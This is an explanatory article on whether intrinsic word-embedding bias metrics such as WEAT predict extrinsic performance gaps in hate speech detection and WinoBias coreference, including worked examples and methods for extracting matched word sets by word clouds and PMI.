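# Making intrinsic and extrinsic bias metrics measure the same bias: word sets extracted from downstream datasets

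## What do intrinsic and extrinsic bias metrics measure, and why compare them?

Programs that process language learn from text written by people, and they pick up social stereotypes from it. Researchers measure this bias in two main ways. An intrinsic metric measures bias in a model's internal representations of words, or in the probabilities it gives them, before the model is used for a task. An extrinsic metric measures bias in what a system does on a task, usually as a difference between social groups. For example, a hate speech filter might catch more of the abuse aimed at men than of the abuse aimed at women.

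Intrinsic metrics are much easier to compute than extrinsic ones, so it would be useful if they predicted extrinsic scores. Researchers can test this by computing both scores for many models and checking whether they correlate. The comparison means little, however, if one score concerns gender and school subjects while the other concerns gender and occupations. One remedy is to take the words for the intrinsic metric from the dataset used for the extrinsic one.

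### Words as vectors

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Embeddings are based on the idea that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces to linguists of the 1950s. The simplest embedding counts a word's neighbours. In Wikipedia text, "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near "cherry" 442, 8 and 2 times, which gives "cherry" the vector (442, 8, 2). The vector for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670), and the vector for "information" is (5, 3982, 3325).

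The usual measure of how similar two such vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The dot product v · w multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. Dividing by the two lengths keeps frequent words, which have long vectors, from looking similar to everything. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. With the counts above, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

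Practical embeddings are shorter and denser, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers with no clear individual meaning. The software package word2vec produces them by training a classifier to distinguish a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words, then keeping the classifier's weights as the vectors. An extension, fastText, also learns vectors for fragments of words and adds them up, which helps with rare and unknown words. Both produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. Language models such as BERT compute contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding sentence.

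Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. The vector arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They argued that a difference between the distances from "nurse" to "woman" and from "nurse" to "man" suggests bias. Closeness to "woman" alone doesn't prove bias, because nurses are people and the word is also fairly close to "man".

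### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most common intrinsic metric for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), applies that comparison to whole groups of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times people as they sort words by pressing one of two keys. Someone who associates flowers with pleasantness responds faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key. Instead of response times, WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word embeddings.

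The test needs four word sets. T1 and T2 hold the target words, for example stereotypically male occupations in T1 and stereotypically female ones in T2, and must be equal in size. A1 and A2 hold the attribute words that the test compares the targets with, for example male words in A1 and female words in A2.

The calculation starts with a single target word t. Its association is a difference between two average cosines:

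s(t, A1, A2) = mean of cos(t, a) over the words a in A1 − mean of cos(t, a) over the words a in A2

A positive value means that t lies closer to A1, a negative value that it lies closer to A2. The test statistic then adds up these associations over T1 and subtracts their sum over T2:

test statistic = sum of s(t, A1, A2) over T1 − sum of s(t, A1, A2) over T2

Because this number grows with the length of the lists, researchers usually report the effect size, which uses means and divides by the spread of the associations:

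effect size = (mean of s over T1 − mean of s over T2) / standard deviation of s over all target words

To illustrate the steps with invented cosines, let T1 be "engineer" and "carpenter", T2 be "nurse" and "secretary", A1 be just "he", and A2 be just "she".

| Target word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| carpenter | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
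| nurse | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| secretary | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The mean association is 0.15 for the male occupations and −0.20 for the female ones, so the difference of means is 0.35. The test statistic is 0.30 − (−0.40) = 0.70. The sample standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.206, which gives an effect size of about 1.70. (Dividing by the number of words in the variance, instead of that number minus one, would give 1.96, so it matters a little which convention a program follows when the lists are short.)

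An effect size of 1.70 is close to the maximum, which is 2 in general but 1.73 for four target words with the sample standard deviation. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups of target words separate, and they can separate cleanly even when the differences in cosine are small. If every association in the table were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the effect size would still be 1.70.

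Caliskan and colleagues used a permutation test to judge whether a score could be due to chance. They pooled the target words, split them in half in every possible way, and counted how often a split gave a larger statistic than the real one. Four words allow only six splits, so although the real one gives the largest statistic, this is weak evidence against chance. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits.

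Caliskan and colleagues took their word sets from the psychological studies they wanted to replicate, and ten of these sets are now standard, known as WEAT 1 to WEAT 10. Three of them concern gender. On GloVe, a static embedding trained on 840 billion words and symbols from the web, the effect size was 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words (WEAT 6), 1.06 for mathematics and arts with male and female words (WEAT 7), and 1.24 for science and arts (WEAT 8). The online psychological study behind WEAT 6 had found an effect size of 0.72 among 38,797 people. Caliskan and colleagues warned that the WEAT and human effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words and those of the original test are people.

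### Gaps in hate speech detection

An extrinsic metric takes more work because it requires a system trained for some task and a downstream dataset, meaning task data that has correct answers and lets one tell the social groups apart. Studies of static embeddings mostly use two tasks. One is hate speech detection, where a classifier labels each tweet as hateful or not.

Three standard measures describe how well such a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high.

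Suppose a test set contains 100 hateful tweets about women and 100 about men. The classifier flags 80 tweets about women, 60 of which are hateful, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. It flags 90 tweets about men, 72 of which are hateful, for a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.72. The performance gap, male minus female, is 0.05 in precision, 0.12 in recall, and 0.09 in F1 (0.76 for men and 0.67 for women).

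Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, measured this kind of gap after labelling English tweets by hand as targeting men, women or neither. They looked at precision and recall separately because false alarms censor harmless speech, while missed cases leave abuse online. Before any change to the embeddings' bias, classifiers built on fastText had a precision 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower. Recall was 6 points lower for tweets targeting men with either embedding. The direction of the bias therefore depended on which error was counted and, for precision, on which embedding was used.

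The groups can also be defined by who seems to have written the tweets. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, used an existing statistical model of dialect to sort tweets into white-sounding and African-American-sounding groups, then compared performance on the two. People and classifiers often mistake African-American English for hateful language. A classifier that makes this mistake silences the people who wrote the tweets, whereas one with poor recall for tweets that target women exposes those women to attacks.

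### Gaps in coreference resolution

The other common task is coreference resolution, in which a system works out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test of gender bias for this task, WinoBias, a dataset of 3,160 sentences built around 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and then uses a pronoun for one of them. Occupations count as male or female according to US labour statistics. The percentage of women ranges from 2 for carpenters to 95 for secretaries, and the two groups nearly meet in the middle, with salespeople (48 percent) counted as male and editors (52 percent) as female.

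There are two types of sentence. In Type 1, only knowledge of the world settles what the pronoun refers to. Katô and Miyao quote the example "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," where "he" is the physician because the person with too many clients is the one who hires. In Type 2, the grammar helps. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient," "him" cannot be the secretary, since English would then require "himself" or "herself".

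Both examples are pro-stereotypical, because the pronoun's gender matches the gender that dominates the occupation. Changing "he" to "she" and "him" to "her" makes them anti-stereotypical, but the right answer is still the physician. A system that ignored gender would do equally well on both versions. The extrinsic metric is therefore the precision, recall or F1 on the pro-stereotypical sentences minus the same score on the anti-stereotypical ones.

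Zhao and colleagues tested three systems, and none had a gap near zero. On the development half of the data, the best system of the time, a neural network, had an F1 of 76.0 on pro-stereotypical Type 1 sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. On Type 2, where grammar offers a second clue, it scored 88.7 and 75.2. An older system based on hand-written rules had a larger gap on Type 1, scoring 76.7 and 37.5. The average gap across the three systems and both types was 21.1 points.

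WinoBias is deliberately hard, so a large gap on it shows that a system relies on gender when it has few other clues, not that it makes gendered mistakes all the time. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders throughout a set of ordinary documents, the neural system's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, because the system relied little on the stereotype when it had enough other clues.

### Why compare them

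Researchers compare the two partly because intrinsic metrics are easier to compute. WEAT needs only word vectors, four lists of words and some arithmetic. Getting an extrinsic score for the same embedding requires training a whole system on top of it and finding test data with the right labels. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found that a third of the papers on gender bias that they reviewed reported only intrinsic metrics. They suggest this may be for convenience, since intrinsic metrics work with many kinds of text and template, while few datasets have the correct answers needed to measure a performance gap.

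Intrinsic metrics lack a clear link to harm. Orgad and Belinkov give the example of a system that filters job applications. If its recall is lower for women, it passes over qualified women more often than qualified men, which clearly harms those women. If an embedding places male names closer to career words and female names closer to family words, it is much harder to say how that affects any particular person.

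Work on debiasing, which means altering an embedding so that it contains less stereotype, assumed that bias in an embedding affects the applications that use it. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of a search engine that might use an embedding to rank the web pages of computer science students. If the embedding puts computing terms closer to male names, and two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, John's page would rank higher. They concluded that their debiased embeddings could "be used in applications without amplifying gender bias", but they based this on crowd workers' judgements and standard tests of embedding quality, and had not measured bias in an application.

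Zhao and colleagues provided some evidence for the assumption. They replaced the names in the neural coreference system's training data with neutral codes, then retrained it with debiased vectors. The gap on Type 1 sentences fell from 21.3 points to 7.9, and on Type 2 from 16.1 to 0.9. But this is one before-and-after comparison of one debiasing method, and it doesn't show whether a lower intrinsic score generally goes with a smaller gap. If it doesn't, a team could keep improving its WEAT scores while its software's users notice no difference.

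Answering the general question requires many embeddings with different amounts of bias. Each embedding is one data point, plotted by its WEAT score and the performance gap of the system built on it. A correlation coefficient then summarizes the relationship as a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever a higher score on one metric always goes with a higher score on the other, even if the points follow a curve.

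Bias scores from an embedding can correlate strongly with data from outside it. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by how much closer they lay to female words than to male ones, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US statistics. But this result relates embeddings to facts about society, and a developer needs to know how a system behaves.

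When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this, they found no correlation between WEAT and performance gaps that held across tasks and languages, and they advised researchers to measure bias in applications directly. Katô and Miyao doubted that the comparison was fair. WEAT 7, one of the word sets in the earlier study, concerns the stereotype that boys are good at mathematics and girls at the arts, while WinoBias concerns the stereotype that doctors are men and secretaries are women. Both are called "gender bias", but an embedding could contain a lot of one and little of the other. A weak correlation between the two metrics might mean that bias in an embedding has little to do with bias in the systems built on it, or only that the metrics measured different biases.

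## When do two metrics measure the same bias?

WEAT 7 compares eight mathematics words, such as "algebra" and "geometry", with eight arts words, such as "poetry" and "sculpture", while WinoBias uses 40 occupations. Both use the gender words "he", "him", "she" and "her", but they share no target words. A WEAT score depends only on the words in its own lists, so moving "algebra" and "geometry" towards "he" could make the WEAT 7 score very high while every occupation stayed equally close to "he" and "she". The two biases may well occur together in embeddings trained on real text, because the same culture produced both, but the WEAT formula doesn't guarantee this.

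Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues saw less of a problem, describing WinoBias as matched to the WEAT tests as directly as possible because both use common career words. That description fits WEAT 6 best, and they had replaced the names in WEAT 6 with words like "man" and "woman" because WinoBias contains no names. But none of the career words in WEAT 6 ("executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career") is among the 40 occupations in WinoBias, and the test contrasts them with family words such as "home" and "wedding". WEAT 6 therefore measures whether women are closer to family than to work, while WinoBias concerns which jobs people associate with women. An embedding could place "office" and "salary" close to "she", which would lower its WEAT 6 score, and still associate "secretary" with "she" and "physician" with "he".

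Whether two metrics measure the same bias depends on which groups they compare, what they associate those groups with, which words represent each, and how the scores are signed and combined. Two metrics can both be labelled "gender bias" and still differ in these ways.

### Groups and associations

Two metrics of racial bias can compare different groups. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) correlated intrinsic and extrinsic metrics across 19 language models. One intrinsic metric used StereoSet, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Most of its "race" groups are nationalities or countries, such as Norway, Ukrainian and Saudi Arabian. An extrinsic metric used BOLD, a dataset of sentence openings from Wikipedia that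 a language model completes, with the groups Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. To compare only the groups that both datasets contained, Cao and colleagues had to treat "Japanese" as Asian and "Britain" as White.

The racial WEAT sets (WEAT 3, 4 and 5) use first names, such as Adam and Darnell, while the extrinsic metric that Katô and Miyao used for race groups tweets by dialect. A man called Darnell may tweet in standard English, and a tweet in African-American English may not contain a name.

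Sometimes a word set represents a group only indirectly, through a correlated trait. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed a Spanish test for bias against migrants, and no standard one existed. They used names that people in an earlier study had ranked as lower or upper class, reasoning that class correlates closely with being a migrant. This is a reasonable workaround, but a high score could reflect class bias as much as bias against migrants.

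Two metrics can cover the same groups but measure different associations. For English hate speech detection, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the performance gap between tweets targeting men and tweets targeting women with WEAT 6, 7 and 8, which link gender to careers, mathematics and science. It's hard to see why the distance between "geometry" and "he" should affect how often a filter misses abuse of men. The relevant association would be between gender and hatefulness, so this mismatch is much worse than the one with WinoBias.

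### Judgements, words and register

Hatefulness in turn is easy to confuse with unpleasantness. The unpleasant words in WEAT 3 include "grief", "cancer", "poverty" and "divorce". A tweet about a relative's cancer is unpleasant to read but isn't hateful, while "idiot" and "stupid" are typical of abuse and aren't on the list. Cao and colleagues picked 20 toxic words by hand from comments that people had labelled as toxic. Only one of them, "kill", is also among the 25 unpleasant words of WEAT 3. (When they gave their intrinsic metric the toxic words, most of its correlations with toxicity metrics rose.)

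The same word can also refer to different things in different texts. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, found that "librarian" leaned male in English Wikipedia, although Americans stereotype the job as female. Most librarians mentioned in Wikipedia held high posts, such as Librarian of Congress, which men have usually filled. An embedding trained on Wikipedia may therefore contain a different stereotype of librarians from the one used in a test based on labour statistics.

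Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that almost all the mathematics, science and arts nouns in the Spanish version of WEAT were grammatically feminine, like "geometría" and "escultura". Words that share a grammatical gender lie closer together in an embedding, which meant the translated test partly measured grammar, so they replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form.

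They also had trouble with register. To get more Spanish words for changing the bias of their embeddings, they added near neighbours from an existing language model. These were mostly formal words of the kind found in news and scientific articles, so they suit tweets badly. The names in the migrant test are also a poor fit, because people on Twitter tend to refer to each other by @ mentions. One way to handle register is to measure its effect separately. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) has language models rate from 1 to 5 how much social consensus there is behind a stereotype. It measures the effect of identity by comparing neutral statements about two groups, and the effect of style by comparing neutral and social-media wording about one group.

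### Direction and scoring

Suppose now that the groups, associations and words all match. The scores can still fail to correlate if one has a direction and the other doesn't. Katô and Miyao ran into this with Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), an intrinsic metric that trains a classifier to tell the two attribute sets apart and then applies it to the target words. If the classifier gives the words in T1 an average probability of 0.4 of being negative, and those in T2 0.6, the original RNSB takes the shares 0.4 and 0.6 and computes how far they are from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is about 0.02. Swapping the two groups also gives 0.02, because the divergence is never negative. Katô and Miyao replaced it with a signed version:

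signed RNSB = (average for T2 − average for T1) / (average for T2 + average for T1)

This gives 0.2 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. The sign matters because correlation studies deliberately make some embeddings biased against the stereotype. If a system's performance gap rose linearly from −0.2 to 0.2 as the embedding's signed bias increased, a plot against the unsigned score would look like a V, and the correlation would be near zero.

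Even with signed scores, a match doesn't always predict a positive correlation. The word sets that Katô and Miyao used for hate speech put the attribute words in opposite orders for gender and race:

| | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Male words | White-sounding words |
| T2 | Female words | African-American-sounding words |
| A1 | Hateful words | Unhateful words |
| A2 | Unhateful words | Hateful words |
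| Gap in the system | Male minus female | White minus African-American |
| Expected correlation with the precision gap | Negative | Positive |
| Expected correlation with the recall gap | Positive | Negative |

In the racial case, a higher WEAT score means that African-American-sounding words are closer to hateful ones. A classifier built on such an embedding should flag more of the tweets that sound African-American. It will raise more false alarms, so its precision for this group falls, but it will also miss fewer hateful tweets, so its recall rises. The gap, measured as the white score minus the African-American score, therefore grows for precision and shrinks for recall. The two effects partly cancel in F1, so its gap may hardly change. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected a clear positive correlation in every plot, for both precision and recall, but by this reasoning a perfectly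 matched pair of metrics would show one only for precision.

With more than two groups, a simple difference no longer works, so Cao and colleagues used the variance of the group scores. Variance doesn't show which groups have higher scores. In an invented example, four groups have toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The variance is 0.0075, and it stays the same if the scores are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. An intrinsic metric could show the first pattern and an extrinsic metric the second, and their variances would be equal even though a different group bore the harm in each.

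The make-up of the test data affects the score too. Orgad and Belinkov trained a classifier to predict people's occupations from short biographies, in a dataset where over 90 percent of the nurses are women. When they tested the same classifier on a subset with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the sum of its precision gaps fell from 0.22 to 0.02, while the sum of its recall gaps barely changed (2.35 and 2.38). Precision, unlike recall, depends on how common each occupation is among the men and women in the test data, so a precision gap can reflect the dataset as much as the model.

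Two metrics that use identical word lists may still measure different things. Bommasani and Liang applied several intrinsic metrics to word2vec embeddings with the same lists and compared the results with US employment statistics for 104 professions. Their own metric, which compares average associations much as WEAT does, correlated with the statistics in every setting. Some others didn't, and one had a strong negative correlation. They traced the negative correlation to that metric's formula, which for "scientist" adds the word's closeness to "man" and to "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other.

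They also argued that bias is always relative to a reference, which could be equal association with every group, the labour market as it is, or a model's training data. For WEAT the reference is equal closeness, and for WinoBias it is equal performance on both kinds of sentence, so a score of 0 on one needn't correspond to 0 on the other. In Katô and Miyao's results, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still led to an F1 gap of around 0.1 on WinoBias. An offset like this doesn't weaken a correlation, but anyone who took a WEAT score of 0 as proof of a fair system would overlook the remaining gap. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warned against replacing WinoBias with WEAT.

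### What an unmatched study can't tell

If WEAT 7 and the WinoBias gap don't correlate, bias in embeddings may have no effect on coreference systems, or it may have a large effect but only through the occupation words. Both explanations predict the same result, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Katô and Miyao made this the main argument for matching. Once the metrics are matched, a weak correlation is evidence against a real link between them.

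It still isn't conclusive, because either metric may be noisy. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann et al., 2022) separates a metric's validity (whether it measures the right thing) from its reliability (how free it is of random error). Words that are rare in the training text tend to get unreliable vectors, and a WEAT score based on them would correlate poorly with anything. A metric may also work only in part of the range. The paper compares this to asking schoolchildren to calculate 8!, 9! and 10!, which separates the best from the very good but gives everyone else a zero. A bias metric could likewise distinguish high from extremely high bias but be useless for the moderate levels that matter in practice.

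Orgad and Belinkov showed that the relationship between an intrinsic and an extrinsic metric can depend heavily on whether both use the same dataset. They compared versions of their occupation classifier that had been debiased in different ways, using an intrinsic metric called compression, which measures how easily gender can be recovered from a model's internal representations. When they computed compression on the biographies used for the extrinsic metric, it accounted for more than half of the variation in one measure of the classifiers' bias (r² = 0.567). When they computed it on WinoBias sentences, it accounted for almost none (r² = 0.025). Someone who ran only the WinoBias analysis could easily have concluded that the representations had nothing to do with the classifiers' behaviour.

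### Convergent and predictive validity

Social scientists have dealt with similar problems for decades, because they often measure things they can't observe directly. They call the thing they want to measure, such as intelligence, a construct, and a test for it, such as an IQ test, an operationalization. Construct validity is the degree to which differences in scores correspond to differences in the construct. For bias metrics, the construct might be an embedding's tendency to link occupations with genders, and WEAT with a particular set of words would be one operationalization.

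Bommasani and Liang turned this theory into a series of tests for bias metrics, two of which are relevant to correlation studies. A metric has convergent validity if it correlates with other credible metrics of the same construct. It has predictive validity if it predicts credible metrics of related constructs. Bommasani and Liang didn't test their embedding metric for convergent validity, because agreement with an earlier metric is weak evidence unless that metric is credible, and they thought none was.

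How to interpret a result depends on which of the two a study tests. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023) treats the results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and of Cao and colleagues as evidence about predictive validity. A predictor needn't measure the same thing as what it predicts. A barometer, for example, measures air pressure, which helps to forecast rain. As evidence about prediction, the result of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues is unambiguous. Developers were using the standard WEAT sets to predict bias in applications, and the sets predicted it poorly, whatever the reason. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT began as a way to show that embeddings contain human-like associations, and became a predictor only later, by "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

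Katô and Miyao asked a different question, whether a particular bias in an embedding carries over into the systems built on it, and answering it requires both metrics to concern the same bias. Their criticism therefore doesn't undermine the advice to test applications directly. But it weakens the further claim by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that even targeted changes to an embedding's bias had no reliable effect downstream, because in English the targeted words came from the lists for careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts, not from the tasks.

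### Strong correlations can mislead too

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Bias benchmarks often agreed weakly, with some correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues did not call those benchmarks bad, since two of them could capture different but equally legitimate ideas of bias.

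More surprisingly, they found that a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed more than two gender tests from different benchmarks. We would expect the reverse if the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such. A benchmark's format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another language model, influenced the rankings more than the group it was about. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) addresses the same problem by putting nine bias benchmarks into a common framework, so that researchers can vary a test's content and design separately.

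BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about short texts. For example, if a text states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, the model might be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that, in the models they tested, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

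This warning applies especially to matched metrics, because matching makes two metrics more alike. If both use the same words, those words may produce some of the agreement, and an experiment that changes an embedding's bias may change both scores without either influencing the other. We would expect matched metrics to correlate strongly if the intrinsic score predicts the extrinsic one, but a strong correlation is not enough to show that it does.

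### The case against tuning

If a WEAT score predicts bias in coreference only when its words come from a coreference dataset, it is not a general warning about an embedding. It applies only to the task for which the developer already has test data, so testing the system may be simpler.

Before Katô and Miyao's study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argued that an engineer can either search for a combination of word lists, embedding algorithm, task and bias modification method in which the intrinsic metric happens to be predictive, or build the system and measure its bias. They suspected that the second might take no more work than the first. For static embeddings, they seem to be right. A matched metric for hate speech needs tweets labelled for hatefulness and for social group, and those labels are also the hard part of the extrinsic metric. The matched metric avoids training the system,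 but training one coreference model took Katô and Miyao about an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. Cao and colleagues likewise advise choosing the metric closest to the application. They recommend aligning an intrinsic metric with the intended use as the second-best option, when this isn't possible for every application.

Van der Wal and colleagues give two reasons to keep measuring bias inside models anyway. The first is to find causes. If a translation system reproduces gender stereotypes about professions, fixing it in a way that also works in other uses requires knowing what in the system is responsible. A metric matched to the task is well suited to this, because it isolates the association that might be producing the errors. The second reason is that companies put the same language model into many different applications. Tests of one application may be of little use for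 predicting bias in the next, whereas knowing the model's internal bias would at least help in deciding what to test for, although the tests would still be needed. Matching the metric to a task is a serious drawback here, because a new application may have no dataset to take the words from.

An intrinsic metric could be less than fully general without being tied to a single dataset. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues said that an intrinsic metric has to target the type of harm expected in the application, which is a looser requirement than using the application's own words. A good list of gendered occupations might work for coreference, translation and screening job applications. To show this, one would have to take the words from one dataset and use them to predict the performance gap on another. Orgad and Belinkov's result is not encouraging, although it concerns compression and not WEAT.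 The biographies and the WinoBias sentences are both about gender and occupations, but the metric computed on one had no relationship with bias on the other.

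## How are word sets extracted from a downstream dataset?

How easily word sets can be extracted depends on how the dataset was made. Zhao and colleagues wrote the WinoBias sentences around a fixed list of occupations, so researchers can copy the words from that list. A collection of tweets or comments may have labels such as "hateful", but it has no word list, so researchers have to work out which words are typical of each label. Cao and colleagues did this by eye, using word clouds. Katô and Miyao first ranked the words with a formula, then chose from the highest-ranked ones.

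### Copying the words from WinoBias

Zhao and colleagues wrote the WinoBias sentences from templates with slots for two occupations and a pronoun, and these slots contain the words required for WEAT. Katô and Miyao used the 20 mostly male occupations as T1, the 20 mostly female ones as T2, "he" and "him" as A1, and "she" and "her" as A2.

WEAT requires target sets of equal size, and WinoBias already has 20 stereotypically male and 20 stereotypically female occupations. The only complication was "construction worker", which has no vector of its own because it is two words. Katô and Miyao averaged the vectors for "construction" and "worker".

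WEAT gives every word in a list the same weight, so "carpenter" (2 percent women) counts as much as "salesperson" (48 percent women). This is a crude picture of the labour market, but the lists are meant to measure the same bias as WinoBias. WinoBias separates male from female occupations at the same point, so a more refined list would match it less closely.

Copying a word doesn't guarantee that its vector has the intended meaning, though. The occupations that Zhao and colleagues list include "sewer", meaning someone who sews, but a static embedding has just one vector for that person and for the drain. A smaller problem is that "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so its vector mixes two grammatical roles, while the vector for "him" has only one. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary documents, they had to use the part of speech to choose between "him" and "his".

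### Choosing from word clouds

Cao and colleagues worked with Jigsaw Toxicity, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Their intrinsic metric was the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), a version of WEAT for language models. CEAT normally compares words for social groups, such as "man" and "woman", with pleasant and unpleasant attribute words. Cao and colleagues kept the group words and replaced only the attribute words.

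To find the new words, they made one word cloud from the toxic comments and another from the non-toxic ones, then picked 20 words by hand from each. A word cloud shows a text's most prominent words, with more prominent words in larger type. Apart from two common vulgarities, the toxic words are "stupid", "idiot", "ignorant", "racist", "crap", "kill", "dumb", "ridiculous", "damn", "pathetic", "hate", "corrupt", "garbage", "fool", "hell", "disgusting", "criminal" and "violence". The anti-toxic words include "agree", "thank", "respect", "responsible", "truth" and "glad". Only four of the 20 anti-toxic words ("health", "love", "friend" and "happy") are among the 25 pleasant words of WEAT 3.

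Most of the toxic words are the kind people use in online arguments, which is the point of taking them from the comments. But Cao and colleagues give no rule for choosing them, so someone else looking at the same word clouds could easily pick a different 20.

How the word clouds are made also affects which words are chosen. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, examined ways of finding the words that distinguish two groups of texts. They note that several word cloud programs drop function words such as "the" and "of", then compare each remaining word's share of the two texts. Common words show the largest differences in share, even when those differences are due to chance. This may be why the anti-toxic list contains "like", "right" and "top", which have no obvious connection with civility.

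Dropping function words has a drawback too. Monroe and colleagues studied US Senate speeches about abortion, where "her" is plainly a political word, but a standard list of function words would have removed it. The same list would remove some of the most useful gender words.

### Ranking words by PMI

Katô and Miyao needed a more systematic method because they wanted four word sets for gender bias in hate speech detection and four more for racial bias. Their data came from a public collection of about 100,000 English tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful, spam or normal. They merged abusive and hateful tweets into one class, hate speech, and put spam and normal tweets into the other. Counting merely abusive tweets as hate speech probably explains why general swear words are so prominent in the extracted lists.

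Each tweet also needed a social group label. For gender, Katô and Miyao used the hand-labelled test set from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, which by their count contains 1,837 tweets targeting men, 1,594 targeting women and 11,569 targeting neither. So the gender words come from the same tweets that the extrinsic metric uses.

They ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

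PMI(l, w) = log2 [ p(l, w) / (p(l) p(w)) ]

Here l is a label and w is a word. The PMI is positive if the word is more common under label l than elsewhere, negative if it is less common, and 0 if it is equally common under every label. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) uses the same measure on words that language models generate about politicians. In its example, "pregnant" should have a high PMI with the label "female", whereas "successful" and "intelligent" would have a PMI of about 0 with every gender in a world without bias.

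To get the probabilities, Katô and Miyao assumed a simple model called Naive Bayes. In this model, someone writes a tweet by first choosing a label l with probability μ_l, then drawing each word independently from a distribution for that label. The probability of drawing the word w under label l is θ_l,w. The independence assumption is the "naive" part. People don't write tweets this way, but the model lets us estimate the probabilities by counting. The natural estimate of μ for "hateful" is the share of tweets that are hateful, and the natural estimate of θ for "idiot" under "hateful" is the share of words in hateful tweets that are "idiot".

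Under this model, p(l, w) is μ_l θ_l,w and p(l) is μ_l, so μ_l cancels out in the formula. That leaves

PMI(l, w) = log2 [ θ_l,w / (sum of μ_l' θ_l',w over all labels l') ]

The numerator is the word's frequency under one label, and the denominator is its frequency in the dataset as a whole.

### Why rare words get the highest scores

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 tweets of ten words each, and 30 percent of the tweets are hateful. The hateful tweets have 30,000 words and the others 70,000. The word "idiot" occurs 60 times in the hateful tweets, a frequency of 0.0020, and 7 times in the others, a frequency of 0.0001. Its overall frequency is 0.3 × 0.0020 + 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00067. Dividing 0.0020 by 0.00067 gives about 2.99, whose base-2 logarithm is 1.58.

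The table adds three words with invented counts. "Numpty" is a mild British insult that two people happened to use. "Kettle" appears in ten hateful tweets, which could happen if a rude joke about a kettle was popular that week.

| Word | Count in hateful tweets | Count in other tweets | PMI with "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| numpty | 2 | 0 | 1.74 |
| kettle | 10 | 0 | 1.74 |
| idiot | 60 | 7 | 1.58 |
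| thanks | 6 | 70 | −1.93 |

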